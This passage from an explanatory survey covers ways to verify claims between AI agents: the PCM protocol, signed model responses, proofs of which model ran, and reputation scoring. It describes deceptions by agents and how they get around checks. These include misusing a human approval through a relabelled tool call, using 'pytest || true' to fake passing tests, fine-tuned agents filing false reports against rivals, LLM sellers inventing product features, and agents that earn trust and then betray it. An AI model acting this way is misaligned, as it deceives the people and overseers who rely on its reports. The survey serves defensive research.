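- **Failed:** the evidence is invalid or contradicts the claim, or the claim has an improper form.

B rejects a message if any claim in it fails verification. If a claim is only unproven, B can decide how much to trust A's word. In Ghosh's demonstration, B accepts the refund request, which includes a record of Alice's approval. When A adds a claim about the tests without evidence, B marks the message as unproven. When A alters one hash in the approval record, B rejects the message.

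The hard part is deciding whether a genuine record supports a particular claim. For instance, agents choose the labels of their own tool calls, so A could label a harmless request to read a file "refund-81-approved", get Alice to approve it, and present her approval as permission for the refund. An early draft of PCM would have accepted this. The current version requires three linked records: Alice's approval, the question she answered, and the action the question was about. B can also require that the approval cover this exact refund.

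Test results allow a similar trick. The command `pytest || true` reports success whether or not the tests pass, so even an honest executor would produce a misleading record of it. PCM therefore accepts only simple commands that start with a test program from a fixed list. It also does not choose an interpretation when common programs read the same text differently. For example, some read the internet address 0127.0.0.1 as 127.0.0.1 and others as 87.0.0.1. In an earlier draft, this difference let a sender appear to prove that it had contacted a server it had never reached.

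Agents receive permission through grants. Alice's grant allows A to request refunds on order 81, up to $200, for one hour. Only a person can approve the first grant in a chain, and it lasts at most 24 hours. If Alice lets A pass the permission on, A can give another agent a limit of $100 but not $300, and A cannot extend the deadline. Both the signer and the receiver check that each grant is at least as strict as the one before it. An attacker who takes control of A can still request an unnecessary refund of $200, but B will reject a request for $500. Grants have short time limits partly because PCM cannot revoke them early.

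### How well the protocol caught lies

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages based on real tool calls and human approvals. Of these, 712 contained lies, such as invented events, altered records, reused messages and expired permissions. PCM rejected 626 of the lies, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10. Ghosh also built models of six deployed protocols from their specifications and ran them on the same messages.

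| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain A2A, Google's protocol for messages between agents) | 712 |
| A2A with a signed description of the agent | 712 |
| Sender's signature and intended receiver (uAgents) | 702 |
| Sender's signature, with checks for reused messages (RFC 9421) | 682 |
| Presence of the records in a trusted log (SCITT) | 550 |
| Signed payment permissions (Mastercard Verifiable Intent) | 509 |
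| Signed payment permissions (AP2) | 504 |
| AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 combined | 365 |
| PCM | 10 |

In the combined row, three kinds of signature check together still let through about half of the lies, because none of them ties a claim to a record that someone other than the sender wrote.

The comparison favors PCM, though. Ghosh chose the kinds of lies, and 450 of the 712 concern tests, servers and files, which payment permissions were never meant to cover. Ghosh's organization, Cygnux Labs, also built the reference implementation, Tracekit. In an earlier run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies. Ghosh then fixed three flaws that the benchmark had revealed and tested again on a slightly larger set, so the final score partly reflects tuning to this benchmark. The score is good evidence that the rules work as designed against known tricks, but weaker evidence of how often PCM would fail against attackers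 who invent new ones.

Of 83 honest messages, B fully accepted 69, marked 12 as unproven and rejected 2. In the two rejected messages, the agent correctly claimed to have reached a server, but the server had answered "page not found", which the executor recorded as a failure. Ghosh had set two main targets in advance, that PCM would accept no lies and that it would prove at least 99% of honest claims. PCM missed both, and proved 97.4% of honest claims.

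All 10 accepted lies relied on stale evidence. In five cases, the sender cited a passing test run even though the tests had failed after a later code change. In the other five, the sender cited the first version of a file that had since changed. Each record was genuine but didn't show that the result still held. A receiver can reduce this risk by refusing old records or by computing a file's hash itself. The sender can currently choose which records to show, but Ghosh plans a version that would require it to include every record since the event, so that it cannot hide a later failure.

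The other main limit is that everyone must trust the signer. Anyone who steals its key can forge messages, permissions and records. The executors must be honest too, and even an accurate record of passing tests means little if the tests check nothing important. Still, it is easier to protect one small service than a language model that reads emails and web pages from strangers. The overhead is also low. A message with one claim takes about 4 to 6 kilobytes, the receiver checks it in about a millisecond, and the sender waits about a second for a checkpoint that covers its latest records.

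### Records from a hosted model

Most agents use a language model that runs on another company's computers, often through one or more intermediaries. Any of them could change the request, cut the answer short or substitute a cheaper model. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) cites an audit of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The auditors found 17 such services used in 187 research papers, and about 46% of the access points they tested failed a check of the model's identity.

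AEX is a proposed addition to the interfaces of hosted models. The provider, or a gateway that the client trusts, hashes the client's request and the model's response and signs the two hashes together. The client then hashes what it sent and received. If these hashes match the signed ones, the signer linked this response to this request.

Responses often arrive a few words at a time, so AEX uses a chain of hashes. The chain starts from the request, and AEX hashes each new piece of the response together with the chain so far. Removing, adding or reordering a piece changes the final hash. The last piece carries a signature over that hash, so if the signature is missing, the client knows the response may be incomplete.

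Some changes to messages in transit are legitimate. For example, a company's gateway might add safety instructions to a request or remove private data from a response. In AEX, the gateway signs a receipt that links the message's hash before the change to its hash afterward. The client can see which trusted party made the change, but not whether the change was sensible.

AEX does not certify that the response is true, that there were no hidden instructions, or that a particular model produced it. A dishonest provider could sign the output of a cheaper model. Guan's prototype checked responses in about 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, but this was on a simulator rather than a real model service.

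### Proving which model ran

To learn which model produced a response, a client needs evidence about the computation. The methods here produce that evidence separately from the response, using trusted hardware, cryptographic proofs or spot checks. Watermarks instead put statistical patterns in the generated text.

#### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's operator cannot read or alter. At startup, the hardware computes a hash of the software and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A client can compare this hash with the one it expects. If the software also checks the hash of the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), the client has evidence of which model is running.

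Confidential computing now reduces performance only slightly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models on the same machine with protection on and off. With well-configured software, protection reduced throughput by about 1% to 3%. An earlier study, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), found a loss of 4% to 8% on the previous generation of NVIDIA chips.

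Standard software can still lose 30% to 40% of its performance. Each instruction to the graphics processor passes through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. A model may need hundreds of instructions for each step of its output. Sending them as one prepared batch removes most of the delay. In a synthetic test by Asad and Grunseid, batching cut the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

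Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. They measured only the overhead of the protection, not whether it withstands attack, and they left out the time needed for startup and for checking the hardware's signature. A client who uses this method must trust the chip makers and hope nobody finds a way around the protection.

#### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, such as a Merkle root. With each response, it supplies a proof that a model with those weights produced the output from the given prompt. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else, so the weights can stay secret.

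A checker can verify a huge computation without repeating it. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying a large matrix W by a list of numbers x, and there is a classic way to check the product y. The checker picks a list of random numbers r and computes rW once in advance. For each new x, it then tests whether r · y equals (rW) · x. With a matrix of 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, this takes about 10,000 multiplications instead of 25 million, and a wrong y passes only if its errors happen to cancel out. Full proof systems extend random checks to every step of the model.

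Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced one such system, FlashProve, in November. It works on a version of Llama 4 with about 400 billion parameters and keeps the weights secret. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times what running the model requires. According to *Maverick* (2026), FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds on one H100 processor to prove the next token after a 1,024-token prompt, and the client takes about 21 seconds to verify the proof. By default, each proof covers only one output token.

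A second system, Sable, covers the whole response. Solberg (2026) reports that proving 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and costs 6.4 cents. Across the tests, proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Solberg estimates that zkLLM, a system from 2024, takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token.

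Sable has other drawbacks. The proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 megabytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Each proof also leaks some information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model, so the present version suits only models whose weights are already public.

The proof is also for a slightly different model from the original. Ordinary language models use rounded decimal numbers, and tiny rounding differences between machines can change the output. Sable runs a version that uses only whole numbers, so every correct run gives the same result. When both versions choose their most likely next token, they agree 86.3% of the time. On two newer Qwen models, the whole-number version scored within two percentage points of the original on tests of general knowledge and math. A provider would have to serve this version for the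 proofs to apply to the outputs its customers receive.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by proving the output of unmodified model services. So far this approach is much slower, and one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies the resources needed to produce proofs as the main obstacle for the field.

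*Maverick* has the client hand the large matrix multiplications to a server and check the results itself. The server does no extra work, and the client stores only 3.3 gigabytes for a model whose weights take up about 400 gigabytes. But the client has to take part in running the model, so this method does not produce a proof that one agent could attach to a message for another.

#### Spot checks

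Spot checks take less computation because they examine only part of the work. In the simplest version, a checker reruns some of the recorded requests on the advertised model and compares the answers. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, shows that if a substitute model would fail the comparison on a share ε of requests, it passes n random checks with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. After 100 passed checks, one can say with 95% confidence that ε is at most about 3%, and after 300, at most about 1%.

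This works only if the real model gives nearly the same answer each time. Zhou found that consistency varied by a factor of 5.8 across nine models from seven providers. A checker has to allow for more variation in the less consistent models, which makes a substitute harder to detect.

The provider must also commit to its evidence before it knows what the client will check. Under an earlier method called SVIP, the client asks for evidence after receiving the response, so a dishonest provider can serve everyone from a cheap model and run the advertised one only when a client asks. Liu (2026) prevents this in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*. The provider records a summary of the model's internal activity at each token and publishes a Merkle root of these summaries with the response, before the client chooses which ones to inspect.

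Liu tried 17 ways of substituting another model, including models trained to imitate the summaries, and the method detected all 17. It added at most 2.1% to the running time when the provider handled 32 requests at once, but 18.5% when it handled one at a time. The provider could still run both models and publish summaries from the advertised one, but in Liu's tests this saved only about 3% compared with honest service. The largest model tested had 9 billion parameters, and a determined attacker might do better against the statistical test than Liu's attackers did.

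*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses the same order to check the computation itself. The provider commits to every intermediate value and then reveals the values along a random path through the network. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the whole computation. But checking a few random paths can miss a small change elsewhere.

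| Method | Added cost for the provider | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | About 1–3% with good configuration | Depends on the chip makers and on the protection holding |
| Sable | 41–50 times the running time | Large proofs, unsuitable for secret models |
| FlashProve | 70–95 times | Covers one token of the output by default |
| Committed summaries, checked at random | Up to 2.1% with 32 requests at once | A statistical test, tried only on small models |

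For most business uses today, trusted hardware looks like the practical choice. Full proofs make more sense for occasional audits or single high-stakes decisions, where a few cents and a few minutes matter little. None of these methods shows that the answer is right. A proof will be valid even if the advertised model misreads $1,850 as $7,850.

In a chain of agents, the checks also need to cover every agent. Zhou shows that one agent whose work nobody can verify breaks the guarantee for all the agents after it. A proof that the payment agent ran the right model is of limited use if its input came from an unknown program.

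### What is in use and what is still a draft

Signed agent cards are among the most established of these tools. An agent card is a short document that describes an agent's skills and how to contact it. Version 1.0 of A2A lets the card's owner sign it. The signature covers the card but not the messages the agent later sends, so it caught none of the lies in Ghosh's test.

Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes how a company might use such signatures. The system that builds an agent signs the agent's card and records the signature in a public append-only log. When the agent starts, other software checks that the card came from the expected source and belongs to the program that is running. Unsigned cards still work, so teams can adopt the system gradually. Red Hat stresses that none of this shows that an agent has the skills its card lists, and it does not offer the work as a supported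 product.

An agent can also gain new tools after someone has signed its card. Zhou therefore proposes certificates that include a hash of the agent's complete list of tools, so any change to the list invalidates the certificate until a person or organization approves it again.

Payment companies have developed signed permissions called mandates. A mandate records who authorized a purchase, within what limits and until when. According to Ghosh, the main specification, AP2, has reached version 0.2 and is now managed by the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that also develops standards for passwordless login. AP2 does not yet let one agent pass its permission to another. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is a draft at version 0.1.

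In 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, released RFC 9942 and RFC 9943. They describe how to register signed statements in a transparency log and issue receipts for them. Both were written for supply chains in general and do not specify which records would support an agent's claim.

A common format for records of agents' conversations is at an earlier stage. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes one that covers messages, tool calls, results and, where available, the model's reasoning. It is partly meant to help companies meet legal duties such as those in the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and companies to keep the logs, generally for at least six months. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit, and the IETF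 has not endorsed it. The first version, from February 2026, was set to expire on August 29. PCM and AEX are also proposals by individual researchers, not standards.

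## The case for reputation scores

Suppose a firm has two agents that each read 500 supplier invoices a month. One misreads 1% of its invoices and the other misreads 10%, so about 55 readings a month are wrong. The firm's one employee can check 500 readings a month. If she picks them at random, she will find about half of the errors. If she checks only the weaker agent's work, she will find about 50 of the 55. To know which agent is weaker, the firm needs a record of how each one did in the past.

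A reputation score condenses such a record into one number. Advocates argue that checking every message takes a lot of effort, and that a track record helps predict where fewer checks are enough. They also argue that agents have a reason to behave well if a bad record means less work in the future. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) calls this effect the "shadow of the future," a phrase borrowed from the political scientist Robert Axelrod.

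The prospect of losing future work deters fraud only when the expected loss exceeds the gain. Suppose a selling agent earns $5 on each honest job, and each job has a 99% chance of leading to another. Its future jobs are then worth $5 × 0.99/0.01, or $495, on average. If every fraud is discovered and ends all future work, a fraud that brings in an extra $200 doesn't pay, but one that brings in an extra $1,000 does. If only half of all frauds are discovered, the expected loss falls to about $248, so a fraud that brings in an extra $300 pays.

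Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd, in *A Survey of Trust and Reputation Systems for Online Service Provision*, treat the incentive to behave well as a side effect of scoring. Predicting behavior and providing an incentive are worth separating because a score can fail at either while succeeding at the other. A lower score will not help a weak model read smudged scans, but it still gives the firm a reason to check the model's work. An agent that behaves well only because it expects checks will have an excellent record, but that record is a poor guide to what it will do when the checks stop. The two aims can also conflict. If the firm checks a trusted agent one fifth as often, the expected penalty for each lie falls to one fifth of its previous level, unless the firm raises the penalty for a discovered lie.

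A record is also useful only for the kind of work it covers. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives the example of a smart contract (a program that holds money on a blockchain) that protects $10 million and needs a security audit. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, and ten security tasks that only an automated scanner checked. Another has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and human experts confirmed 85% of the audits. A single overall score would favor the first agent. The paper proposes a separate score for each type of task, with a note of how strict the checks behind it were. A policy would then use these scores to decide who gets a job, what data the agent may see and how closely to verify the result. The paper reports no experiments and leaves open how a new agent with no record should get its first job. Possible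 answers include practice tasks and a deposit that the agent loses if it performs badly.

### From feedback to a score

The best-known scoring rule is Jøsang and Ismail's Beta reputation system. It treats each job as a success or failure and assumes that the agent succeeds with some fixed but unknown probability. Before there is any feedback, every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After r good reports and s bad ones, Bayes' rule gives a beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1. The score is the average of that distribution:

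score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The formula treats every agent as if it started with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so an agent without a record scores 1/2. This keeps an agent from getting a perfect score after a single good job. After seven good reports and one bad one, its score is 8/10, or 80%. The imaginary reports matter less as real ones accumulate. With 70 good reports and 10 bad ones, the score is 87%, close to the actual success rate of 87.5%.

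The reports do not have to be whole numbers. A buyer who is half satisfied can add 0.5 to each count, and a large transaction can carry more weight than a small one. A system can also discount reports from raters with poor records of their own. Because agents change, the system can multiply both counts by a forgetting factor before adding each new report. With a factor of 0.9, a report loses about two thirds of its weight after ten more reports.

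Reputation scores don't help if the feedback behind them is poor. *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* (Yu and Singh, 2002) cites a finding that eBay ratings were almost always positive, and that buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were highly correlated. Users apparently returned favors and retaliated for complaints. A score based on such ratings is a poor measure of reliability.

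### Weighting ratings by the standing of the rater

If an agent has dealt with only a few others, it can ask them about the rest, and then ask those agents in turn. EigenTrust, introduced in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003), repeats this process until the trust scores stop changing. It was designed for file-sharing networks, where malicious users were offering fake or damaged files.

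Each participant i counts its good downloads from participant j, subtracts the bad ones and replaces any negative result with zero. It then divides these numbers by their total, so that everyone has exactly one unit of trust to give out. This prevents a liar from gaining influence by awarding an accomplice a million points. If cᵢⱼ is the share of i's trust that goes to j, the system repeats the following step until the scores settle:

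new score of j = (1 − a) × Σᵢ (score of i × cᵢⱼ) + a × pⱼ

The sum gives more weight to ratings from participants who have high scores. The last term returns a fixed share a of all trust to a few participants whom the designers trusted from the start, and pⱼ is participant j's part of that share.

A small example shows why the last term matters. Suppose A gives all its trust to B. B gives 80% to A and 20% to C, which once sent B a good file. C and D are accomplices and give all their trust to each other. Without the last term, trust that reaches C and D never leaves, so they eventually hold all of it. If the system returns 20% of all trust to A in each round, A ends up with 41% and B with 33%, while C and D together hold 26%. The accomplices still gain from B's one good experience with C, but they can't collect all the trust. The method depends heavily on choosing honest participants for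 the starting group.

In simulations where up to 70% of participants offered only bad files, EigenTrust held bad downloads to about 10% of the total. Half of those would have occurred anyway, since honest participants mistakenly shared a bad file 5% of the time. The attackers used fairly simple strategies, and the simulation assumed that the scores were computed correctly. In the version without a central server, several participants compute each score and take a majority vote, and Kamvar and colleagues note that a single group with more than 40% of the network could influence the result.

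They also found that always choosing the participant with the highest score is a bad idea. In a test with 20 honest participants, one attracted more and more downloads until it was on course to handle nearly all of those it could serve. It is better to choose with probability proportional to the score and to reserve a 10% chance for participants with a score of zero, so newcomers can build a record.

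EigenTrust assumes that someone who provides good files also gives honest ratings. Kamvar and colleagues describe an attack on this assumption, in which one group provides only good files and uses the standing it earns to recommend a second group that provides only bad ones. A system can instead keep separate scores for an agent's work and for its reports about others. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, with each language-model agent keeping Beta scores with a forgetting factor for every other agent it deals with. An agent can also ask witnesses about another agent. By default, it disregards a witness whose report differs too much from its own belief, unless that witness has already earned its trust.

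With three misleading agents among five, their system answered 83.0% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 33.3% without the reputation mechanism. But that mechanism also has every agent use a language model to check each message it receives, so the experiment doesn't separate the value of the record from the value of the check. It also doesn't show that a record can reduce the amount of checking.

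### Scoring agents that report each other

A platform that relies on agents to report one another's misconduct needs to know which reporters to believe. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated three competitive settings: marketing on social media, rival chatbot services and fishing boats on a shared lake. Half of the agents were good and half were bad. In one version, the bad agents ran on a model that Ye and Steinhardt had fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. In the others, a prompt told the bad agents to win at all costs, sometimes with hints about misusing reports.

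At first, the platform removed every agent that anyone reported. The fine-tuned agents broke the rules. In the marketing and chatbot settings, they also filed false reports against competitors, which nobody had trained them to do, so the platform removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because a rival that overfishes harms everyone on the lake.

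Ye and Steinhardt's first reputation rule, RepVote, scores each agent on the accuracy of its reports. If a verifier has confirmed v of an agent's reports and rejected f, the agent's score is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

This is a Beta score with a more generous start. Each agent begins with two imaginary valid reports and one imaginary false one, which gives it a score of 2/3. After three valid reports and one false one, its score is 5/7, or 71%. When an agent reports another, the platform adds the reporter's score to the target's suspicion total and runs a check only when that total reaches 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a check with a single report. An agent whose only report was false has a score of 1/2, so its next report triggers a check only if other reports, from it or from other agents, bring the target's total to at least 2/3.

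An agent can exploit this rule by mixing valid and false reports. If it files one valid report for every two false ones, its score settles near 1/3 and never falls below it, so two reports against the same target are still enough for a check. One response is to count each false report k times, but the score still settles at some level for any fixed mix. With k = 3, for example, an agent whose reports are half false settles at 1/4. The final rule, EscRepVote, increases the penalty with each offense. The first false report counts k times, the second 2k times, the third 3k times, and so on. The table shows the scores under all three rules, with k = 3.

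| Record | RepVote | Each false report counts triple | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 valid, 1 false | 71% | 56% | 56% |
| 10 valid, 10 false | 52% | 28% | 7% |
| 100 valid, 100 false | 50% | 25% | 0.7% |
| 950 valid, 50 false | 95% | 86% | 20% |

The last row shows a drawback. Under EscRepVote, the total penalty grows with the square of the number of false reports, while credit for valid ones grows only in proportion to their number. An honest agent that is wrong 5% of the time will therefore lose most of its influence if it reports often enough. This hardly matters in simulations of 15 rounds, but a platform that runs for years would probably need a way to discount old mistakes.

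Ye and Steinhardt measured how well each rule removed bad agents while keeping good ones, on a scale where 1 is no better than removing agents at random. The next table gives the results for the fine-tuned bad agents.

| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove agents that report falsely | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
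| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing every false reporter works very well against agents that constantly abuse reports, but it also punishes honest mistakes, and with the chatbots it did worse than chance. EscRepVote was more dependable, coming first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent and beating RepVote in 10.

The reduction in checking was less impressive. In 8 of the 12 cases, EscRepVote needed less checking than a rule that checks each report, but the amount ranged from 37% less to 71% more, and the average reduction was only about 1%. In this experiment, reputation mainly improved decisions about which agents to remove. The experiment also used a very small verifier model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and none of the bad agents tried to deceive it directly.

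### Experience and gossip

The results so far measure how well a system predicts which agents are bad. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents behave better when reputations exist. Its system, RepuNet, has no scoring formula. After two agents interact, each writes a short description of the other and scores that agent from −1 to 1. Each also describes and scores its own standing. An agent that is especially pleased or displeased can gossip about its partner to a third agent, which then updates its own opinion. Agents use these opinions to decide whom to stay in contact with.

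Ren and colleagues tested 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, in three scenarios. The first was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 points and the other gets none. In the second, agents decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving program, which is inconvenient for each member but benefits everyone. In the third, an investor gave money to a trustee, the money doubled, and the trustee could either share it as promised or keep more. The table shows the average rates of cooperation, participation and successful investment over the last five rounds of five runs.

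| Condition | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy program | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Cooperation collapsed in all three scenarios without RepuNet. With it, cooperative agents formed dense clusters and cut off those with low scores. Gossip added little, at least in a group of 20 where agents could soon learn about each other directly. About 90% of the gossip in the energy scenario was positive, so agents would rarely have heard a warning. Reputation among agents may therefore have the same weakness as eBay's ratings, although the agents had no obvious fear of retaliation.

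The differences are large, but their cause is less clear. Agents may have cooperated because they expected to lose partners otherwise, or because the instruction to reflect on their own standing reminded them to behave well. Ren and colleagues also included no agents that tried to manipulate reputations, for instance by spreading false gossip about a rival.

### Penalizing dishonesty without knowing the truth

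In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of incentives and reminders more carefully. In their simulated marketplace, language models wrote product listings to compete for buyers and often invented features, such as "fully waterproof". Telling the models to be honest did not help much, and between 63% and 80% of the features they added under competitive pressure were still false. Four models acting as buyers chose a listing with one invented feature over an honest listing for the same product at least about 80% of the time.

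The marketplace cannot check every product. It sees only complaints, and some of those come from satisfied customers by mistake. Yang and colleagues' rule, CARP, lowers a seller's reputation r, which ranges from 0 to 1, by

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

D is the seller's complaint rate, τ is the complaint rate that the marketplace tolerates, and c sets how severe penalties are overall. In the study, τ was about 7.5%, a little above the 5% rate of mistaken complaints that an honest seller would receive, so an honest seller usually gets no penalty. The marketplace can estimate this threshold from the complaint rates of its best sellers, as long as most sellers are fairly honest. Reputation also recovers slowly on its own, and a lower reputation means fewer sales.

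The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty heavier for sellers with good reputations, because buyers scrutinize a trusted seller's claims less and each lie therefore produces fewer complaints. With λ at 3.6, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much for the same excess complaints as one with a reputation of zero. This is one way to check trusted agents less while still keeping them honest, although λ depends on an assumption about how quickly scrutiny fades.

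CARP was the only penalty in the comparison that did not reduce honest sellers' sales. Honest sellers kept 96% of their sales under a standard Beta score and 91% under a flat penalty for every complaint. CARP also gave the best overall result for buyers and honest sellers, whichever of the four models played the sellers. Part of the benefit arose because a dishonest seller with a low reputation reaches fewer buyers even if it keeps lying.

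The penalty alone barely changed how much the sellers lied. They lied less only when Yang and colleagues added a short note to a seller's context after each round in which its reputation had fallen. The note told the seller to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have reduced them, but it didn't mention honesty. When the note stayed in the seller's memory, the share of invented features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for two open-weight models, and by 17 and 34 points for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without memory, the sellers went back to lying as soon as their reputations recovered.

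A general reminder to reflect, with the same length and timing, had no effect, so the sellers were not just responding to an extra paragraph of text. Explaining the penalty in the prompt from the start worked less well. Sellers wrote about correcting themselves, but about half of the features they added were still false.

This is fairly good evidence that a model can respond to a loss of standing, but only if something helps it connect the loss to its own conduct. A real marketplace could send sellers such a note but could not make their owners pass it on. Owners who lose money might well pass it on, or rewrite their agents' instructions themselves, in which case the incentive would work through the owner.

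The rule also has to work against sellers that try to exploit the complaints it forgives. When Yang and colleagues told a seller to lie just enough to stay below the threshold, it misjudged the limit and lost its reputation. A perfectly calculating seller could avoid all penalties, but it would mislead only about 2% of buyers. That figure rises to 12.5% if honest sellers receive four times as many mistaken complaints, and the method fails entirely when lies produce hardly more complaints than honest mistakes do.

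All complaints in the simulation came from buyers. The agents in Ye and Steinhardt's study filed false reports against competitors, and a seller could do the same here by posing as a group of unhappy customers. CARP would punish the victim because it uses only the complaint rate. A real marketplace would at least have to limit complaints to people who had bought something. Yang and colleagues did not test rivals that collude.

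### Earning trust in order to betray it

An agent can also behave well until it has earned trust and then cheat when the stakes are high. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built up by rating each other and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

The Beta score reacts slowly to such a change. After 100 good reports, an agent has a score of 99%, which falls below 80% only after 25 bad ones. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the same agent would start at 92% and fall below 80% after two bad reports. But three good jobs would then bring it back above 80%, so an agent that alternates between honesty and fraud could keep a respectable score. Making scores recover slowly after a bad report, as EscRepVote does, helps with this. No setting can prevent the first fraud,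 because until then the agent's record looks the same as an honest agent's.

The simplest protection is to limit how much a trusted agent can do unchecked. The firm could check only a few of that agent's small payment orders but check every order above $10,000, whichever agent wrote it. This follows from the earlier calculation, where the loss of future work deterred a $200 fraud but not a $1,000 one. Giving large transactions more weight in the score also helps, since an agent then can't easily build a good record from trivial jobs.

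A system can also look at what the agent is doing now. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for groups of agents that answer the same question. In the paper's example, the agents must find the center of a circle. Seven honest agents answer (3, −1), which is correct, and three dishonest ones with excellent records answer (3, 1). If the system weights votes by past performance alone, and each dishonest agent has a weight of 0.9 while each honest one has 0.3, the wrong answer wins by 2.7 to 2.1, even though a simple majority vote would have chosen the correct one.

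MiniRep adjusts each agent's weight for the quality of its current answer. It measures how closely the answer agrees with the others, and uses a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) to judge whether the answer seems correct. A separate classifier checks for signs of manipulation, such as text that tries to override instructions. MiniRep can block an answer or reduce its weight. It also limits the combined influence of agents that share one underlying model, so that five copies do not count as five independent sources. After choosing the final answer, it updates each agent's records of long-term quality, recent quality and suspicious behavior.

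Zhang and colleagues tested groups of ten agents, three of them dishonest, on 100 tasks from each of three sets. They combined four mixes of models, four choices of which agents were dishonest and seven kinds of attack, for 112 conditions per set. They compared MiniRep with seven other methods, including a simple majority, Beta scores and EigenTrust. The table gives the average scores, with the best competing method in each column.

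| Task | No attack: best other method | No attack: MiniRep | Attack: best other method | Attack: MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | 59.25% | 66.75% | 54.37% | 61.95% |
| HumanEval Pro, programming | 79.50% | 77.75% | 77.92% | 78.15% |
| GoEmotions, labeling emotions (exact match) | 21.50% | 21.75% | 19.59% | 21.16% |
| GoEmotions (partial credit) | 36.42% | 34.42% | 34.87% | 33.94% |

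MiniRep did best on MATH, where it beat every other method in 84 of the 112 conditions. But its lead was almost the same with attacks (7.6 percentage points) as without them (7.5), so most of the gain seems to come from picking better answers in general rather than from resisting betrayal. Results on the other tasks were mixed, and for programming the lead under attack was only about a quarter of a percentage point.

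In two of the seven attacks, agents first build a good record and then cheat. Zhang and colleagues examined these attacks more closely on programming tasks with one mix of models. MiniRep beat the best other method in five of eight conditions and tied in two, but its winning margins were only 1 to 3 percentage points, or one to three tasks out of 100. On MATH, with the same kind of mix, it won in all 28 conditions, eight of which involved such attacks. This suggests that checking the current answer helps against betrayal when answers are easy to compare and judge. The tests left out the debate itself, so the dishonest agents had no chance to persuade the others before the vote.

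MiniRep has to run its checks on every answer, so it gives up much of the saving that a good record was supposed to bring. It also assumes that the system knows which agents share a model. Zhang and colleagues consider this reasonable where a registry, such as one based on the draft standard ERC-8004, lists each agent's model. But an attacker could register three copies of one model under different names, and the limit on their combined influence would no longer apply.

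## How often different models make the same mistake

Voting and repeated checks work best when agents make mistakes on different items. Software engineers tested a similar assumption in N-version programming, a method first proposed in 1978. Several programmers write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority output. The method assumes that the versions will fail independently.

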